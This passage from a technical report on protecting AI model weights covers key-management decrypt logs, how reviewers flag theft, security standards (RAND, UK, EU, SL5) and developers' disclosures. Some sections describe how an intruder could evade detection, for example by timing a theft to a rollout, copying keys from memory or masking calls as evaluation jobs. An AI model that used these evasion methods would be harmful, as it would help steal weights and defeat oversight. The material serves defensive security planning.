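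AWS offers a ready-made alternative, Insights, which flags unusual changes in an account's management calls. Its baseline comes from past activity and doesn't include the company's plans, so a legitimate rollout could register as more unusual than a slow theft. A developer should test whether Insights counts decrypt calls before relying on it.

### Harmless decrypt calls from checkpoint writers

Checkpoint writers that use multipart uploads add many decrypt entries without reading any saved checkpoints. If the example run saves its 14 TB as 2,048 files and S3 makes at least one decrypt call per file, its 48 daily saves add at least 98,304 entries a day, nearly twice as many as the rollout adds.

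If the review rule wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 entries, the writer alone causes about ten false alarms a day. Reviewers may then be tempted to exclude the writer's entries, and they would miss a thief who uses its identity.

It is better for the program to make a narrower exception, accepting the writer's decrypt calls for files in the save under way and flagging any for a finished checkpoint. The storage log can confirm the difference because it lists uploads and downloads separately.

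The rule is much simpler if the writer has no decrypt right, because every decrypt attempt under its identity is then an error or an attack. The KMS refuses the attempt in either case. This is another reason to prefer client-side encryption or single uploads for checkpoints.

### A thief who waits for the rollout

An intruder who controls replica 42 can avoid most of these flags by waiting for the rollout, when the replica's identity is expected to request these files. The count per session would reveal a second download of the whole model, but the intruder can let the replica's own software download the weights and then copy them from memory, so that the log contains exactly the 51,200 entries the company expected.

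With client-side encryption, an attacker can copy the data key that the replica legitimately requested, and no rule applied to the KMS log can detect this. The storage log can help reveal the theft if the attacker downloads the file again, and outgoing network traffic can help if the attacker sends the weights out of the company.

Evaluation jobs can also hide improper decrypt calls. The review program looks for a job that matches each call, and a researcher who submits a job with their own code creates that match. A human reviewer would have to compare the code with what the researcher was supposed to be testing.

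Dreymann and colleagues similarly consider misuse of an Azure key vault hard to detect, because reading a secret is often legitimate and an attacker can blend in with ordinary users. They suggest looking for unusual network addresses and access patterns, such as refused requests to many vaults from one address.

They recommend alerts on secrets that people seldom use, such as the passwords of emergency accounts, because almost any access to them is worth checking. A company could do the same for archived checkpoints. It could also plant a decoy, a file that looks like an unreleased model and has its own master key. No job has a reason to load the decoy, so a single decrypt call with that key is enough to raise an alarm. But the decoy won't catch an intruder on an inference server who takes only the model the server already runs.

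### Who keeps the logs

Someone who can both decrypt weights and delete logs can remove much of the evidence. Azure customers manage their own log files and may delete them, and an AWS trail delivers its files to a bucket that the customer controls. AWS's 90-day history is a useful backup, but it is too short to cover both events if a thief copies a checkpoint and gets its key six months later.

The example company should therefore send its logs to a separate account where neither the key administrators nor the people who run training and inference can change them. A retention lock, as described for checkpoints, would prevent early deletion. The company could keep the logs for as long as a stolen model would be valuable, perhaps several years.

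CloudTrail can encrypt its log files with a KMS key. AWS explains that a reader then needs both storage permission and decrypt permission, as for a checkpoint. The logs should have their own KMS key, because otherwise an administrator who deletes the checkpoint key also makes the record of its use unreadable.

### What a response can still stop

The four flags differ in whether the KMS has released a key by the time the company sees them. When a call is denied, the KMS has refused the key. It usually also denies a call with the wrong context if the policy restricts labels. If the policy doesn't restrict them, or if the flag is for a call with no matching job or an unusual number of calls, the company learns of the problem only after the KMS has released a key.

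The time available to stop a thief depends on his connection speed. At 10 gigabits per second, copying the 2 TB of weights takes 27 minutes. If the log entry arrives after five minutes and software withdraws his access immediately, he has copied 375 GB, or 19% of the model. However, according to Barking Iguana, a change to a grant usually takes effect within seconds but can take several minutes. If the withdrawal takes another five minutes, he has copied 750 GB. At 100 gigabits per second, he has the whole model in 2 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as the average log entry took to arrive in Cox's measurements.

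With client-side encryption and one data key per checkpoint, withdrawing decrypt permission doesn't stop a thief who already has the key. The company has to block his storage access or network connection instead, and even that is too late if he has already copied the encrypted file.

An automatic response can also interrupt legitimate work. If the software wrongly disables the inference identity at 09:30, it stops the rollout halfway. A company might automate the response for training checkpoints, which few jobs read, and have an engineer confirm it for the released model.

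After a theft, the log helps show what was taken. If the company knows that an intruder controlled replica 42 for three days, it can list every data key that the KMS released to that session. Dreymann and colleagues describe this as the way to decide which secrets to treat as compromised. The company can't replace stolen weights as it would a stolen password, so for checkpoints the list mainly shows which models the intruder may have. Without logs, the company would have to assume that the intruder has every model the replica's identity was allowed to decrypt.

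No one knows how often such reviews catch a thief. Dreymann and colleagues explain what attacks look like in the log, and Cox measured how fast entries arrive, but neither reports a detection rate. The documentation from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft doesn't give one either, and the rule above is untested. A company could measure its own rate by having staff attempt, say, 20 thefts of a harmless test model, half of them during rollouts, and counting how many the reviewers notice before the copy is complete.

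## What standards ask for and what AI developers disclose

Most published standards for AI security call for encrypted weights, but few specify who may decrypt them. S3 and Azure Storage encrypt every new file by default, so a developer can satisfy a rule about encryption at rest without creating a separate permission to decrypt. The standards also differ in how binding they are. RAND and the UK government offer advice, the EU's code of practice commits only the companies that sign it, and the SL5 standard is a first draft.

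### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights introduced the five security levels that several later texts use. It defines each level by the strongest attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level institutions |
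| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The key management system that RAND calls for from SL2 is therefore a defence against fairly ordinary hackers.

RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is less specific about keys. Its section on deployment recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for stored weights, restricting access by role and keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices. The guide doesn't discuss who should hold the keys or control the policy attached to them.

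A developer could follow all of that advice with an encrypted disk and file permissions, without setting decrypt permissions for individual readers.

### The UK guide

The UK's Code of Practice for AI cyber security is voluntary, although many of its provisions use the word "shall". Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned from the security architect Sotiropoulos, explains how to do this with examples for four kinds of organisation.

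In the guide, the firm most like the example company develops a large language model and sells access to it. The guide suggests that this firm encrypt its model files with a standard algorithm, keep the weights in isolated storage, restrict access by role and set up alerts for unusual access.

Sotiropoulos mentions customer-managed keys only in an example about a chatbot's stored conversations. Even if a developer applied that example to model weights, only some clouds would check whether each reader has permission to decrypt them.

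The UK Code contributed to a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). WiredGov reports that the UK will update its Code to match.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance by other means. The rules took effect in August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

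An appendix to the Code lists measures for "unreleased model parameters", and four phrases in it concern encryption directly. "Unreleased" presumably covers a model that customers can use but not download, because the security commitment lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

| Wording in the Code | What it would mean for the example model |
|---|---|
| "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate" | The company encrypts all 1,440 checkpoints, subject to whatever "as appropriate" allows |
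| "encryption with at least 256-bit security" | AES with a 32-byte key qualifies |
| "encryption keys stored securely on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)" | A cloud KMS doesn't fit the literal wording |
| "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory" | No program may leave a plain checkpoint on a local drive |

A developer whose checkpoint writer wraps data keys with a public key could fall short of the 256-bit figure without noticing. By the usual estimate, RSA with a 2,048-bit key provides about 112 bits of security, however strong the cipher on the file.

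The phrase about key storage is the hardest to reconcile with a KMS. A TPM is a chip that protects keys for one computer, whereas a KMS serves many. If the example company followed the phrase literally, each server running its 100 replicas would need a key protected by its own TPM. To withdraw access, the company would have to reach each server instead of changing one policy.

Signatories may depart from the listed measures if they use alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but they must justify the alternatives in a report to the EU's AI Office. The stated objective is to prevent unauthorised access during transport and at rest, so a KMS with HSMs would seem easy to justify. An unencrypted checkpoint on a training server's fast local drive would be harder to justify.

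Other measures limit decryption indirectly:

- The company keeps a register of every device and location that stores weights. This would help it find copies that the KMS doesn't protect.
- It authorises only the software and people that need access to the weights, and checks the list at least every six months.
- It runs background checks on people who might get access to unreleased weights or to "systems that manage the access to such parameters". Key administrators would fall under this even if they can't read a checkpoint.
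- It uses confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested hardware. The Code doesn't say that a key service must check the attestation before it releases a key.

The appendix doesn't mention two-person approval, the separation of key administrators from key users, or a log of decrypt calls. Signatories would still have a practical reason to keep such a log. If a theft of model weights leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The report must include the chain of events as far as the signatory knows it.

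The commitment also exempts a model from these measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A developer can therefore drop the protection from an old model once a more capable model's weights are public, although it may still want to keep the old model's weights from competitors.

### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed text on keys, but also the least settled. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

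The assumed attacker is comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research.

The draft adds requirements to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. It covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves most of the others to later versions. A control such as a log of every decrypt call may therefore still appear in the finished standard even if the draft doesn't mention it.

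Systems that handle the most sensitive models would run in what the draft calls Weight Enclaves. These are groups of machines in a single building, much larger than the single-server enclaves described earlier. Their network has no outside connection, and they run only code that the company has tested and signed.

### Two people for operations on weights and keys

The draft requires two people to approve certain privileged actions, a control called dual authorisation. The company chooses the actions, "with emphasis on operations involving covered models or cryptographic keys protecting them". Covered models are those the company has decided to protect at SL5. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

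According to Thiergart and colleagues, private companies can't vet employees well enough to rule out a spy, so no one should be able to act alone. They suggest that companies enforce this with an approval workflow or by cryptographically splitting a secret between two people.

At the example company, the rule would stop one administrator from giving themselves a decrypt right. The company would have to decide whether a routine restart also counts as an operation on weights. If it does, and 100 replicas each restart once a week, two people would have to approve about 14 restarts a day, including some at night. It would be more practical for them to approve the key policy and the signed inference program, and let the KMS release keys to that program automatically.

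Requiring dual authorisation could also delay an emergency shutdown. In the underlying text, NIST warns organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. The same concern applies to disabling a key during a theft.

### Keys that the host can't reach

An intruder on an ordinary inference server can copy the unencrypted weights because the host (the main processor and its operating system) can usually read the accelerators' memory. The SL5 draft tries to prevent this by requiring each accelerator to have its own protected key store that the host can't open. The accelerator also has an identity key, which the manufacturer might burn into the chip.

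Data would reach the accelerator as follows:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and the state of its firmware to whoever is sending the data.
2. The encrypted data arrives through the host.
3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the memory it is about to use.
4. It decrypts the data and does the computation.
5. It encrypts anything confidential that has to leave, and only then gives the host access again.

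Connections between accelerators need encryption too.

A KMS could then encrypt the data key for the accelerator instead of for a program on the server, which would effectively make the accelerator the key user.

Current chips don't fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected environment in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so the draft urges AI companies to negotiate with them while a chip is still being designed.

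Even a well-isolated accelerator could leak weights by running approved code. If the host is allowed to request many small operations, each harmless by itself, an intruder might arrange them in a sequence that copies confidential data to memory the host can read. The draft calls this a composition attack and says current products have no mechanism against it. It proposes having the firmware accept only approved sequences, or combining many operations into larger units that engineers have checked for leaks. The draft leaves open whether either method suits training and interpretability research.

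### A hard cap on outgoing data

The draft's last line of defence is hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave, which doesn't involve keys but limits how much data can leave per second. The limit should make it infeasible to copy the weights within an acceptable time, even if nobody notices the attempt and every other defence has failed.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, because it depends on the model's size and on the attackers a company expects. For the example model, suppose the company wants the theft of 2 TB to take at least a year:

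2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 63 kilobytes per second

At about four bytes per token, this allows 16,000 tokens per second, or 160 for each of the 100 replicas. That may be enough for text but not for images or video.

A thief could cut the transfer time from a year by compressing the weights. Storing them at 4 bits each instead of 16 would shrink the model to 0.5 TB and reduce the time to three months, though the model would probably lose some quality. A cautious company would calculate its limit from the smallest version of the model still worth stealing.

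The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where it isn't, the draft calls for other controls. The draft also suggests several ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. Programs that need large amounts of data can also run inside the enclave.

The cap makes legitimate copying just as slow. Sending one 14 TB checkpoint to another site would take seven years at 63 kilobytes per second, so the company would have to carry it there on encrypted drives. The draft says the cap may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

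Those drives still need encryption and key control, and the receiving site needs a key that didn't travel with them. But the bandwidth cap would slow a thief who already had the data key, which a key policy can't do.

### Why encryption isn't enough for SL5

The draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, not only around the component that holds the keys. This is because sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation", so an attacker with physical access can attack the chip instead of the cipher. The chip could respond to tampering by erasing its data.

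A bribed administrator may have valid access to keys, and a supplier's encryption device may contain a flaw or a back door. For links between buildings, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It also requires physical protection for cables that carry encrypted traffic out of a secure area. Even with these precautions, Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

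The draft treats a key policy as one layer among several. This seems right for an attacker with the resources the draft assumes, but key control is still useful to a company that can't yet build the kind of facility it describes. Separate accounts, attestation and narrow decrypt rights are available now, and they stop many of the attacks that take fewer resources and are far more common.

### What the developers have published

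The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta, the sixth large developer considered here. Signing commits a company to the Code's security objectives, but it doesn't show how the company manages its keys, particularly since signatories can choose alternative measures.

Anthropic has published the most on the subject. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said it requires two people to authorise access to model weights and limits outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold them. Both measures resemble parts of the SL5 draft. Its paper with Pattern Labs describes a design in which a KMS releases keys to attested code, but doesn't show that Anthropic protects its own models this way.

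**OpenAI** described its research systems, which ran on Azure, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Several people must approve requests for access to storage that holds sensitive weights. This control applies to the storage permission, which is the sensible place for it on Azure. In another post that year, OpenAI proposed a goal for future hardware, that weights stay encrypted until an accelerator loads them.

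Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. By RAND's standard, a commitment to SL2 or above would imply a key management system, but the framework doesn't describe one.

Amazon and Microsoft publish extensive documentation on keys for their cloud customers. AWS's Bedrock documentation is the most relevant, but it covers customers' fine-tuned models. Neither it nor Microsoft's Azure Storage documentation explains how the company protects the weights of its own leading models. A company may sell attested key release without its own AI researchers using it.

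Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) says that the company will let only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models and will protect those models against theft. It doesn't discuss encryption or keys. Meta has also released the weights of many models to the public, and those weights don't need a decrypt policy.

The table covers only the documents just mentioned. "Not stated" means these documents don't say that the company applies the measure to weights. The company may still use it, or may have described it elsewhere.

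| Developer | Encryption at rest | Separate key control | Multi-party approval | Attested release | Decrypt logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed design only | Proposed design only | Yes, for access to weights | Proposed design only | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for access to storage | Goal for future hardware | Not stated |
| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for its own weights; sold to customers | Not stated for its own weights; available to customers |
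| Amazon | Yes, for customers' fine-tuned models | Optional, for the same models | Not stated | Not stated for its own weights; sold to customers | Available for the same models, with the customer's key |
| Microsoft | Not stated for its own weights; default for customers' data | Not stated for its own weights; optional for customers | Not stated | Not stated for its own weights; sold to customers | Not stated for its own weights; available to customers |
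| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The first column is probably the least informative, since the large clouds encrypt stored files by default. The second and fifth columns would reveal more about who can read a checkpoint, but none of the six says it uses either measure for its own leading models.

Some of this silence may be deliberate, since an exact account of who can change a key policy would help an attacker choose a target. The EU's AI Office may know more than the public. Under the Code, each signatory must give the office a report on every model the Code covers, describing all the security measures and any alternatives to the listed ones. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.
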